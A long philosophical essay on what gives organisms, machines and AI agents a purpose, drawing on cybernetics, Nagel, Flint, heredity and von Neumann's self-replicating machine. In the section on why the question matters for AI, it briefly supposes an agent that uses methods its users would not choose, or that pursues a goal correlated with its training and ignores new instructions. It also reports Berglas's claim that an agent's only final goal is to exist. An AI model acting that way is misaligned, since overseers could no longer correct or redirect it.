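# What gives a system a purpose: self-maintenance, heredity and goal-directedness in organisms and AI agents

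## What separates a system with a purpose from one that merely changes

Teleology means explaining a thing or process by the end it serves. People explain much of the living world this way, but very little of the nonliving world. Water runs downhill and a worm crawls toward food. An observer could predict where both end up, but people seriously describe only the worm as going there to get something. Philosophers have disagreed about what justifies this difference since Plato and Aristotle, and *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) shows that thermostats have been part of the argument since about 1916.

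Reaching an endpoint reliably is not enough to distinguish the worm from the water. The worm gets to its food from many starting points and around obstacles, but rain that falls anywhere in a river basin also drains toward the same mouth, and a stream flows around a boulder. The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that a process is goal-directed when it can reach its endpoint by different routes and keeps heading there despite disturbances. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses a similar case to the water, a marble that rolls down the side of a bowl and comes to rest at the bottom. The marble seems to meet Nagel's criterion, so he needed a further condition to exclude it, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure".

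### Nine test cases

The rule that separates the rock from the worm is hard to state, even though the two cases seem easy. The cases between them, and the artificial ones, are harder still. Two of the nine cases below are computer programs, and one of these is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes many steps toward a task. Today such a system is usually a language model with tools and memory.

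| Case | Why it is hard |
|---|---|
| A rock | It outlasts almost every organism, so anyone who takes lasting as a sign of purpose has to explain why the rock has none. |
| A volcano | It has a source of energy and builds its own cone, and new volcanoes sometimes form beside it. |
| A candle flame | Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it helps to keep itself going without being alive. |
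| A spreading wildfire | It keeps itself going as the candle flame does, and its embers also light new fires. |
| A thermostat | It corrects the temperature of a room, but a person chose the temperature. |
| A worm | A small roundworm finds food with about three hundred nerve cells, and it is unclear whether anything inside it stands for the food. |
| A sterile mule | It eats, flees and heals as a horse does, but it has no offspring. |
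| A chess program | It answers moves that nobody foresaw and still heads for checkmate, though it does nothing to keep itself running. |
| A language-model agent | It can change course when a step fails, but a user set the task and a company trained the model. |

People often mark the contrast by calling the rock passive and the worm active. "Passive" has three meanings in this debate, and a claim that is true on one of them can be false on another:

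- having no energy source of its own, like a rock that moves only when something pushes it;
- having no influence on its own copying, like a stretch of DNA that a cell copies whatever its sequence;
- having no offspring like itself, like the mule.

The mule is passive in the third sense and plainly not in the first, as anyone who has tried to lead one will know.

### Functions and goals

"Purpose" can mean either a function or a goal. A function is what a part or trait is for, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. A goal is an outcome toward which a whole system directs its behaviour. Okasha illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. We can ask what the antlers are for, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, because they are a structure and not an activity. Behaviour can have both a function and a goal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer climate,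 we can also say that this is the swallow's goal in flying south.

When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two are usually the same. A bird's dance has the function of attracting mates, which is also what the bird is trying to do. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that function and goal can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. He reasoned that experiments with artificial lights can establish that the plankton's goal is to keep the surrounding brightness roughly constant. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha accepts the point but corrects the biology, since the benefit is more likely that the plankton avoid predators. The plankton follow light as a cue, and the right brightness usually accompanies safety. Under a lamp, they would presumably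 still seek that brightness, even at a depth where it no longer had anything to do with predators. They would then reach their goal without the behaviour serving its function.

### Whose purpose it is

A knife's purpose, cutting, is extrinsic because a maker, user or observer gives it to the knife. An intrinsic purpose arises from a system's own organisation or history. Organisms are the standard example, since they grow, repair themselves and reproduce without anyone assigning them these tasks.

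Self-correcting machines complicate this division. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, saw no fundamental difference between the behaviour of a torpedo homing on its target and that of a cat chasing a mouse. The philosopher Hans Jonas objected, as Nahas recounts, that they had confused serving a purpose with carrying one out. The torpedo serves the purpose of whoever fired it. Earlier, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had written that human beings do things an onlooker would judge useful, and also adopt, by their own activity, the result that makes those things useful. He thought this adoption of a result was missing from self-correcting machines.

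A purpose is extrinsic if it comes from outside the system, but knowing it can still let us predict the system's behaviour very well. For example, a householder chooses the setting on a thermostat, and that setting is the best guide to when the heating will come on. So someone can accept that a machine has a goal, in the sense that matters for prediction, and still deny that the goal is its own.

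### Success and failure

A cause makes something happen, while a norm is a standard by which a system or part can succeed or fail. Only something with a purpose can fail in this sense. If a landslide blocks a river on its way to the sea, the water behind it has not failed at anything, because gravity and the shape of the ground determine what it does. A salmon that swims back to the stream where it hatched and finds the bed dry has failed, but we can only say so if we have some idea of its goal.

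Goals are hard to observe because a system can pursue a goal without reaching it. A complete record of a salmon's movements would show where it ended up, but not the place it was trying to reach and missed. Okasha concludes that a process's actual behaviour leaves its goal heavily underdetermined, meaning that several different goals would fit the same behaviour. Perry gave the everyday example of a person hunting for a pin in a room that contains no pin. The person is searching for something, even though the room contains no object that the search could be directed at.

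Functions also imply a norm, since a part that has a function can malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three things that philosophers commonly expect from an account of biological function. The account should allow for malfunction, show that functions explain something, and distinguish real functions from lucky usefulness. For example, holding up spectacles is a useful thing that noses do, but it is not their function.

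Not everyone accepts that a part can have a function it is unable to perform. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system. On his view, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood to sustain life because of a hole in its septum lacks the function of circulating blood. This view is consistent and doesn't require finding standards in nature, but it prevents a cardiologist from saying the obvious, that something is wrong with the heart.

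### From final causes to teleonomy

Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, gave the idea of purpose in nature its most influential form. He distinguished several kinds of cause. Explaining a statue requires citing its bronze, the sculptor's work and the end that guides that work, which is the final cause. In living things, Aristotle placed the end inside the organism. An embryo develops through an internal principle of change, toward a goal that also belongs to the organism. Plato had instead described a divine craftsman who shapes the world after an eternal model outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often conflate the two views, though they differ on whether purpose is intrinsic or extrinsic.

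Physicians explained the parts of the body by final causes, or purposes, until the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers learned from the new physics to explain change by matter and motion. Explanation by purpose became less accepted in physics and never fully recovered, but it continued in the study of life. Robert Boyle, a mechanist, insisted that mechanical and purposive explanations of organisms were compatible, and Immanuel Kant held in 1790 that human beings cannot help understanding organisms as purposive. Darwin's theory of natural selection then explained how living things come to fit their circumstances without a designer. His contemporaries disagreed about whether he had abolished teleology in biology or revived it.

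By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists had become wary of the language of purpose. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore to lay them, because the second wording seemed to imply that a future event, the laying of the eggs, caused the turtle to come ashore. The behavioural biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who gave this example in 1958, thought this worry confused describing an animal as directed toward an end with claiming that the end causes its behaviour. He proposed the word "teleonomy" for end-directedness in organisms that needs no foresight or designer. He added that engineers had already made such talk respectable by building automata that seek ends.

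Nahas found that the social psychologist Floyd Allport had coined the word "teleonomic" in 1937 to describe a person's conduct in terms of the purposes they seem to be pursuing. There is no evidence that Pittendrigh knew of this earlier use. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later narrowed the term to processes guided by a program, above all a genetic one.

Pittendrigh assumed, without explaining why, that anything organised, whether an army, a room or an animal, is organised with respect to some goal. His account let biologists write that the turtle came ashore to lay its eggs, but it gave them no test for deciding whether they could write the same sort of sentence about a flame.

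### Whether the line is real, and why it matters for AI

There may be no test that separates systems with a purpose from those that merely change. Okasha takes seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. He observes that most of biology gets by without the term "goal-directed", although neuroscientists and psychologists use it. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed also vary widely. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its stream, and someone who understood one of these mechanisms completely would know nothing about the other two. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see intention and purpose where there is none. Perhaps these cases are grouped together because observers react to them in the same way.

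Okasha leaves open whether goal-directedness is an objective feature of the world. He thinks it can count as one only if the processes called goal-directed share something in their inner workings. The psychological evidence is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a flame or a chess program, but it falls well short of showing that there is no fact about which systems have goals, since people can see goals where there are none even if some systems do have them.

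Whether an AI system has goals matters in practice, because predictions of what it will do in new circumstances depend on the answer. The same is true of rats in a test that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses to distinguish goal-directed action from habit. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit. If it stops, its pressing depended on whether it still wanted the reward, which is one of Dickinson's two requirements for goal-directed action. The other is that the animal can learn which action brings the reward. Before the reward was made unattractive, an observer could not have told a rat that would stop from one that would keep pressing.

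A language-model agent that repeats a familiar routine may look the same in ordinary use as one that works toward an outcome. If the usual method stops working, the first will probably stall, and the second will look for another method, possibly one that its users would not have chosen.

It matters just as much whose goals they are. If the agent's only goal is the one in its instructions, new instructions will redirect it. But training might instead have left it pursuing something that was only correlated with what its developers wanted, as brightness is correlated with safety for the plankton. The agent could then behave well throughout testing and go wrong when that correlation fails, and changing its instructions might not help.

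### Six positions

Philosophers, biologists and AI theorists have proposed six main criteria for purpose. On the cybernetic view, a system has a purpose when it corrects its behaviour using feedback about how far it is from some end state. A second view ties purpose to heredity, so that a system has a purpose if it produces successors that resemble it more than they resemble the general population. The third, the selected-effects view, holds that a trait is for whatever its earlier instances did that explains, through selection, why the trait exists now. The fourth criterion is self-maintenance, which requires a system's activity to help produce the conditions for its own continued existence. The fifth comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has goals when an observer can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The sixth requires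 an internal state that represents an outcome and helps produce the behaviour that leads to it.

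## Purpose as behaviour corrected by feedback

The founders of cybernetics looked for purpose in how a thing's behaviour responds to its own errors. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out this view in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The device had to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

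### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a rolling rock counts as behaving. They narrowed this definition in steps, starting with the source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes directly from outside. Stored energy counts as the object's own, even if it came from elsewhere. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive. A soaring bird's is too, because the air currents that carry it remain outside it.

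"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A clock has a use, but its behaviour isn't purposeful in this sense because its hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve someone's goal, but reaching a goal isn't part of how it works, since it can also be fired at random. The paper calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching the target is part of how it works. The term doesn't imply that the torpedo has any part in choosing its target.

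In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that this definition is vague, but defended it by arguing that purpose is a familiar fact about voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects the outcome, and the muscles contract in the right order without further instructions.

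"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if negative feedback controls it. Feedback is positive when some of a system's output returns and adds to its input, as in some amplifiers. It is negative when a signal about the remaining distance from the goal acts to reduce that distance. In a thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, a metal strip bends as the room warms. At 17 degrees the strip keeps the heating on, and at 20 it has bent far enough to break the circuit.

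A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could alter it. Rosenblueth and his colleagues also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the snake example. They seem to have meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some point, and gets it before the strike.

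This definition removes the old worry that purposes require the future to cause the present. The torpedo turns because of the present difference between its heading and the direction of its target. The definition also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the main function of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A machine that chases a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. Patients with damage to the cerebellum show the same pattern when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

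The push that returns a marble to the bottom of a bowl depends on how far up the side the marble is, so its motion depends on its error much as the torpedo's does. The energy test excludes the marble, because its only energy came from whatever displaced it. But that test also makes the thermostat hard to classify. Its strip only switches a furnace, and the energy comes from the furnace, as the soaring bird's comes from the wind, so the thermostat is active only if we count the furnace as part of it.

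Cyberneticians soon dropped the energy test. An early survey of the field, *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, describes energy as irrelevant and signals in closed paths as the real subject. Without the energy test, a definition of purpose needs another way to exclude the marble.

### Persistence, plasticity and independence

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 looked for a definition of goal-directedness that would cover both organisms and machines, whatever their mechanism. Nagel's criterion has two parts, which writers in this tradition call plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means that the system can reach its goal by different routes, and persistence means that it adjusts to disturbances so that it still reaches the goal.

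Nagel made this more exact by describing a system through the states of its parts. Some changes in one part would take the system out of its goal state if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed toward that state if the other parts compensate for some range of these changes. The wider the range, the more strongly directed the system is. Sommerhoff's definition depends on what would have happened under other conditions. A thermostat on a mild day may have nothing to correct, but it would have switched the heating on if the room had cooled.

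Because the marble is both plastic and persistent, Nagel added the condition that Okasha found obscure, that the variables governing the behaviour must be independent of one another. Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Only wiring links the temperature of a room to its furnace, so if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, the room can be cold whether or not the furnace is burning. The marble's position in the bowl and the force of gravity fix the push back toward the bottom, so nobody can vary the push while leaving the marble where it is. The condition therefore seems to exclude the marble and admit the thermostat.

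Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that Nagel's requirement that certain variables be independent does not work. Nagel never made clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries six readings of the requirement.

| What the condition might require | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets this, and so do most real pendulums. |
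| At least two independent forces restore the end state. | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets this, since gravity and magnetism both pull it back. |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated. | This excludes a genuine case. A mammal's kidneys take water out of the blood and its muscles release water into it, but each responds only to the blood. |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces. | This excludes most genuine cases, because a working regulator matches its correction to the disturbance. |
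| They are independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about. | The marble meets this, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance. |
| The causal link between them is not simple and direct. | A pendulum can be as complicated as anyone likes. Bedau imagines one whose length varies with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. |

Nagel eventually settled on the reading that allows for the balance a system brings about. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. If the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

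Bedau's shattered bowl seems a weaker reply to this reading than his other examples are to the other readings. Unhitching the governor leaves both variables in place, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms, but shattering the bowl leaves nothing that could push the marble back, so there is no second variable to be independent of the marble's position. A defender of Nagel could require both variables to survive the disconnection. That would exclude the marble, but it would change the theory. Having a goal would then depend on a separable link from the error to the correction, and an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether that link exists.

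Bedau instead thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom benefits nothing. If the same marble and bowl served as an animal's organ of balance, the marble's motion would contribute to one of the animal's goals. The physics would be the same in both cases, so in his view we couldn't tell from the physics alone which one involves a goal. But to apply this view, we need to know what can benefit. Bedau says that a plant has interests and a whirlpool in a bathtub does not. Most people would accept this, but he grants that explaining why would take a theory of value that he doesn't offer.

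### Letting the marble in

Nagel refused to say that the marble has a goal, because the term would then apply to "well nigh all processes" and would distinguish nothing. An often-cited definition from agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that tries to say exactly what an agent is, covers the marble. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it.

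One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone pauses the program and changes the current guess to 1.8, it will still reach the right answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrote one of their variables at random.

The definition excludes moving billiard balls, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in but does nothing to bring back a drop that has escaped. Flint also excludes a rock on a beach, because although it stays a rock, other configurations don't tend to turn into it. So on his view, lasting a long time is not enough to meet the definition.

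A ball in a valley counts as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone moves it on the way. Flint regards this as a weak degree of optimization, since the ball can recover from few kinds of disturbance. A barrier across the slope would stop it, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint sees no sharp line between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, only a gradual increase in the disturbances that the system can overcome.

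He also asks how easily a tiny change could give a system a different target. This question separates the marble from the thermostat better than Nagel's condition did, because a slight turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new target, while moving the marble's resting place means reshaping the bowl. But ease of changing the target would be a poor test of purpose. Changing what a tree grows into would mean altering the genes in all its cells, so by this measure a tree is closer to the marble than a thermostat is.

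Flint did not offer his definition as an account of purpose. He treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems and sets aside whether optimization needs an intention. A review published beneath the essay objects that he never explains what distinguishes these agents. The reviewer proposes learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without learning as a criterion, the reviewer argues, a discussion of the risks from optimizing systems would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming. That seems right about risk, but learning doesn't seem necessary for having a goal, since a worm that learned nothing would still be looking for food.

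### Feedback somewhere in the history

In *The Purpose of Purpose*, Worley goes further than Nagel or Flint, claiming that purpose is the same thing as feedback that optimizes for a target. He describes a feedback system as having inputs, outputs, a sensor that reads the outputs, and a controller that changes the inputs in response. In a thermostat, one metal strip can serve as both sensor and controller. He uses "goal" only for something that can be completed, such as living to a hundred, whereas a purpose, such as staying alive, may have no end point.

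A spoon has a purpose but uses no feedback. Worley argues that the feedback came earlier, when a person shaped the material and checked the result. He says that a machine-learning model that turns an input into an output in one pass likewise got its feedback during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the model to reduce its errors.

This makes the claim hard to refute, because nearly everything that people make has feedback somewhere in its history. It also loses Rosenblueth and colleagues' distinction between the torpedo and the gun. A craftsman's feedback explains a spoon's function but doesn't give the spoon a goal. The distinction is useful for language models too. A model that produces a single answer is like the striking snake, because it can't get feedback on the result in time to use it. An agent that runs a command, reads the error message and tries another command is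 more like the torpedo, because it corrects itself during the task.

### Absent and ambiguous goals

The 1943 definition does not easily cover a search for something that isn't there. It treats a goal as a relation to another object or event, and it requires signals from the goal for feedback. In Perry's example, a person hunting for a pin in a room without one receives no signals from a pin. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out.

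The natural reply, following Sommerhoff, is that a cat waiting at a mouse hole has the goal of catching a mouse because it would have chased and caught one if one had appeared. Tugby thinks this is the best hope for anyone who wants to define goals by behaviour, but he lists a series of problems. If the cat's owner had offered it salmon just as the mouse appeared, the cat would have left the hole, even though it had been waiting for a mouse. We could add that the cat's psychological and physical state must stay the same until it has had time to act. That does not help with a hawk that tries to kill but always misjudges and only wounds, because everything it does and would do suggests that its goal is to wound. We could also add that nothing must get in the way. But if "getting in the way" means preventing the system from reaching its goal, the definition amounts to the claim that the system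 would reach its goal unless something stopped it.

The test also attributes to Scheffler's cat a goal that it did not have while it crouched there, because the cat would have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared.

Tugby points out that philosophers had the same difficulties when they tried to define fragility by what a thing would do if struck. Many concluded that fragility is a real property that explains why the thing breaks, and he suggests that goal-directedness could be a property of this kind. He doesn't claim to have shown that every behavioural definition must fail. His suggestion would explain how a cat can have a goal it never reaches, but it doesn't give us a new way to find out whether a marble has a goal.

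Feedback can also explain how a system has a goal it never reaches, if we look at the mechanism. A thermostat in a room with a broken window may never get the room to 20 degrees, but the temperature at which it is set to switch off the heating shows what it is correcting toward. A machine that steers toward a light but overshoots it has a goal for the same reason. This explanation relies on internal structure, which the 1943 paper "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" deliberately left out of its method.

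The feedback account also places the goal closer to the device than we might expect. If someone puts a lamp under a thermostat, the strip warms up, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, because the device corrects the temperature of its own strip. Similarly, a torpedo corrects the signal at its sensors, so it will follow a decoy that produces the right signal as readily as it follows a ship. An engineer can open a thermostat and find where it compares the current temperature with the set one. It is much harder to find such a comparison in a cat, and the view that goals are states inside the system has to address that problem.

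### A set point that someone else chose

Critics of cybernetics conclude that a thermostat's goal of 20 degrees belongs to the householder who chose it. Nahas agrees that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. Nagel's side replies that a system's goal depends on how the system is organised now. As Tugby explains, a designer's intention is not necessary, because a regulator that came together by accident would still regulate. The intention is not sufficient either. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) pointed out in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that a weapon's organisation might direct it at innocent victims even though its designer did not intend this.

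The weapon is a good reason to study the machine as well as the designer's plans, but it doesn't show that the goal is the weapon's own. A better reply is that mammals don't choose their set points either. Nobody decided to keep their own body at 37 degrees, so a target from elsewhere can't be enough to rule out the thermostat having a goal of its own. But a person whose body regulated itself to 25 degrees would soon die, while a thermostat set to 5 degrees would work as well as before. A theory based only on how well a system corrects its errors can't account for this difference.

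## Purpose as belonging to whatever produces successors like itself

A thermostat that holds a room at the wrong temperature goes on working, but an animal whose body stays at the wrong temperature will probably die before it has young. Perhaps, then, animals such as worms have purposes of their own because they produce more animals like themselves.

Berglas stated this view plainly in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He claimed that the only final goal any agent has is to exist. When a commenter asked whether a rock also has this goal, Berglas replied that a rock has no goal because it is passive, but that a worm, or more precisely its genes, does have the goal of existing, even though the worm isn't intelligent.

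Someone then asked whether a volcano or water flowing downhill is passive. Berglas replied that by "passive" he meant unable to produce offspring that are like their parents. Volcanoes don't produce volcanoes the way worms produce baby worms, because offspring need genes to resemble their parents. For an AI, he wrote, the equivalent is the ability to run on hardware and pass its intelligence on to later versions. He called this "a little vaguer, but still the same idea".

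The idea in Berglas's essay combines two things, running on hardware and passing something on to later versions. Running on hardware is a way of lasting, which rocks do for longer than computers. Only passing something on resembles what the worm does. Berglas also wrote that AI applications are passive for now because their developers dictate their nature. A program could be passive in that sense and still have many descendants, as a farmer's pigs do.

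### Active and passive replicators

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). This definition covers genes, but also a page that someone photocopies.

Dawkins called a replicator active if it influences its own chance of being copied, and passive if it doesn't. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives DNA that a cell copies but never transcribes as an example of a passive replicator. A gene that sharpens a worm's sense of smell is active, because a worm that finds more food can lay more eggs.

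Untranscribed DNA leaves near-perfect copies of itself, so it passes Berglas's test and fails Dawkins's. Dawkins's test seems the better guide to purpose, because if nothing a stretch of DNA does affects whether copies of it exist, its copies are no reason to think it is for anything.

Dawkins thought that a replicator's success depends on its longevity, how many copies it leaves and how accurate they are. A gene doesn't last in the way a rock does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a gene loses half its substance each time a cell divides, so no physical gene lasts very long. The sequence lasts through its copies, as an old song does, and a worm's genes could have existed for millions of years only in this sense.

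### Fires multiply without heredity

A volcano is a fairly easy case for Berglas because volcanoes rarely give rise to other volcanoes. A wildfire is harder because its embers light new fires, which throw off embers of their own. The biologist John Maynard Smith used fire to show that a thing can multiply without having heredity. How fiercely a new fire burns depends on its fuel and the wind, not on whether it started from a match, an ember from a fierce fire or an ember from a feeble one.

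Heredity requires offspring to resemble their own parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. A young fire is hot like the fire that lit it, but all fires are hot, so this resemblance isn't enough for heredity. Breeders measure heredity by plotting a trait in the offspring against the same trait in their parents. In the simplest definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, heritability (h²) is the slope of the line that best fits these points. If the slope is 1, parents that are 5 mm longer than average have offspring that are also 5 mm longer than average. If it is 0, the average length of the offspring doesn't depend on the length of their parents.

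The breeder's equation uses this slope to predict the effect of selection:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average of the parents selected for breeding and the population average. R is the difference between the average of their offspring and the population average. Because the slope is h², parents at any distance from the population average have offspring that are, on average, h² times that distance from it. The same must hold for the selected parents as a group, so R = h²S.

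Suppose a population of worms has an average length of 50 mm, and an experimenter breeds only from long ones, which average 55 mm. S is then 5 mm. If h² is 0.4, R is 0.4 × 5, or 2 mm, and the offspring average 52 mm. The other 3 mm of the parents' extra length came from things they didn't pass on, such as good feeding. The experimenter can now choose parents that are 5 mm above the new average and gain another 2 mm. If heritability stayed the same, ten generations would add 20 mm.

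Someone could try to breed fires in the same way, by taking embers only from those that burn 50 degrees hotter than average. But h² for fires is close to 0, so the new fires would burn at the old average temperature, no matter how many rounds of selection there were. Improvements can build up in worms but not in fires, which is a much better reason to treat the two differently than the fact that worms have young.

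A survey of real fires would probably still find that they resemble their parents, because embers tend to land nearby, where a forest fire mostly lights more forest and a grass fire more grass. Similarly, a new vent on the side of an old volcano may erupt similar lava because both draw on the same magma. Breeders separate the effects of parents from those of surroundings by moving young animals to other parents' nests and seeing which resemblances remain. If we carried an ember from the forest to a field of grass, it would start an ordinary grass fire, because the resemblance comes from the place and not from the parent.

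But some biologists count certain resemblances that come from sharing a place as a kind of inheritance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kim Sterelny and two colleagues argued in 1996 that a burrow can be a replicator if successive generations use it. Its features affect each generation and reach the next without passing through DNA. Sterelny and his colleagues would deny that a patch of dry forest is a replicator for fires, because on their account copying must come from a process whose biological function is to preserve function, and no part of a fire has that function. This requirement means the account can't be used to explain purpose by heredity, because it already relies on function to explain heredity.

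### Copies that are too good

Perfect copying would stop improvement, just as a lack of heredity does. Every Red Delicious apple tree in the world descends by cuttings from one tree in Iowa, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). If each cutting were an exact genetic copy, the trees would still differ in size, but only because of soil, weather and care, so a grower would gain nothing by taking cuttings from the largest trees. If the grower started with several varieties, the best one could spread, but once it had replaced the others, there would be no inherited differences left to select.

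Biologists usually give three conditions for evolution by natural selection: variation, heredity, and differences among the variants in how many offspring they leave. None of these requires exact copying. Dawkins thought replicators, which are copied accurately, were essential. Critics such as Godfrey-Smith reply that accurate copying is just a special case of resemblance between parent and offspring, and that a moderate resemblance is enough.

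Living things supply some variation through errors. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, one of the grapes in champagne, by cuttings for centuries. It differs from its close relative Pinot noir because of a mutation in one of the three cell layers at the growing tip of the shoot. The mutation makes the plant smaller and its fruit ripen earlier. Each cutting contains all three layers, so the new vine inherits the mutation.

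How far selection can go depends on how many different types can be inherited. Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry distinguished limited heredity, in which only a few types can pass themselves on, from unlimited heredity, in which far more types are possible than any population could contain. A self-sustaining cycle of chemical reactions might have limited heredity, if it can run in three or four different forms. Selection would stop once the best form had replaced the others. DNA has unlimited heredity, since a stretch only 100 bases long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is more than 10⁶⁰.

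This makes heredity a matter of degree in two ways, because offspring can resemble their parents more or less closely, and in few or many respects. Berglas's test, however, gives a yes or a no. Anyone who wants a firm line between the worm and everything simpler has to say how much heredity is enough, and the breeder's equation doesn't supply a threshold.

### A description used twice

Nothing in the argument so far requires a successor to be alive. In 1948, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine like itself, including whatever the new machine would need to do the same. The machine can't examine its own parts and copy them one by one, because a working machine reacts to the examination and changes while it is going on. Nor can it build everything from a written description. For the offspring to have a description too, the original description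 would apparently have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, without end.

Xie (2026), in *Dalek*, which uses the plan for software agents, sets out von Neumann's solution. The machine contains a constructor, which can build anything described to it, a copier, which duplicates descriptions without interpreting them, and a controller. It may also carry a payload, meaning any further machinery that plays no part in reproduction. Finally, it has a description of all of these parts, in some form that stays unchanged during copying. It reproduces in three steps:

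1. The controller has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier, controller and payload.
2. The controller has the copier duplicate the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, detaches the machine and starts it.

There is no regress, because the description covers only the machinery. The offspring gets its description from the copier rather than by construction, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting the contents, as a photocopier duplicates a recipe.

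Using the description twice also determines which changes the offspring inherit. If an accident bends the parent's arm, the offspring's arm is still straight, because the constructor works from the description, not the parent's body. But if an accident alters the description, the constructor builds the altered part into the offspring and the copier copies the alteration, so all later generations inherit it. The offspring can still reproduce if the alteration is in the payload's description, but would probably be sterile if it garbled the constructor's description.

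Cells turned out to work much the same way. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and copies the DNA when it divides. Von Neumann presented his plan five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

His machine would pass Berglas's test, even though a person had designed it. Its payload is another example of why the test needs Dawkins's refinement, because the payload has successors exactly like itself for as long as the line continues but does nothing to bring them about. If the payload were a music box, the number of music boxes would grow, but that growth wouldn't show that playing music was for anything.

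Von Neumann didn't show that such machines would improve. Xie notes that how their complexity could grow remained an open problem in later work. But the plan lets descendants inherit an improvement if one occurs, and the fires have no way to pass one on.

### Who does the copying

Von Neumann's machine gets a lot of help from its surroundings, which supply ready-made parts, energy and motion. Berglas said that a thing with a goal can "actively" produce its offspring, so it matters how much of the work the parent does itself.

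The philosopher James Griesemer defines reproduction strictly, as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a piece that starts a new individual, such as an egg or a seed. Material overlap means that the offspring begins as a part of the parent, and developmental capacity means that it can grow into something that also reproduces. A worm's egg meets both requirements, unlike a photocopy, which meets neither.

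Godfrey-Smith objects that retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, reproduce without material overlap. An infected cell copies the viral genes into its own DNA and later makes new viral genes and coats from its own materials. Apart from some accidental recycling, no part of the new virus was ever part of the old one. Yet retroviruses inherit small variations and evolve quickly, so evolution can't require material overlap. It is also a stretch to say that a virus develops.

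The wildfire also seems to meet Griesemer's standard. An ember is a piece of the parent fire, and it grows into a blaze that can throw off embers. Griesemer doesn't require offspring to be especially similar to their parents, so he can't exclude fires for lacking heredity. Material overlap may be how most living things pass on their organisation, but it isn't enough to make offspring "like" their parents in the sense Berglas needs.

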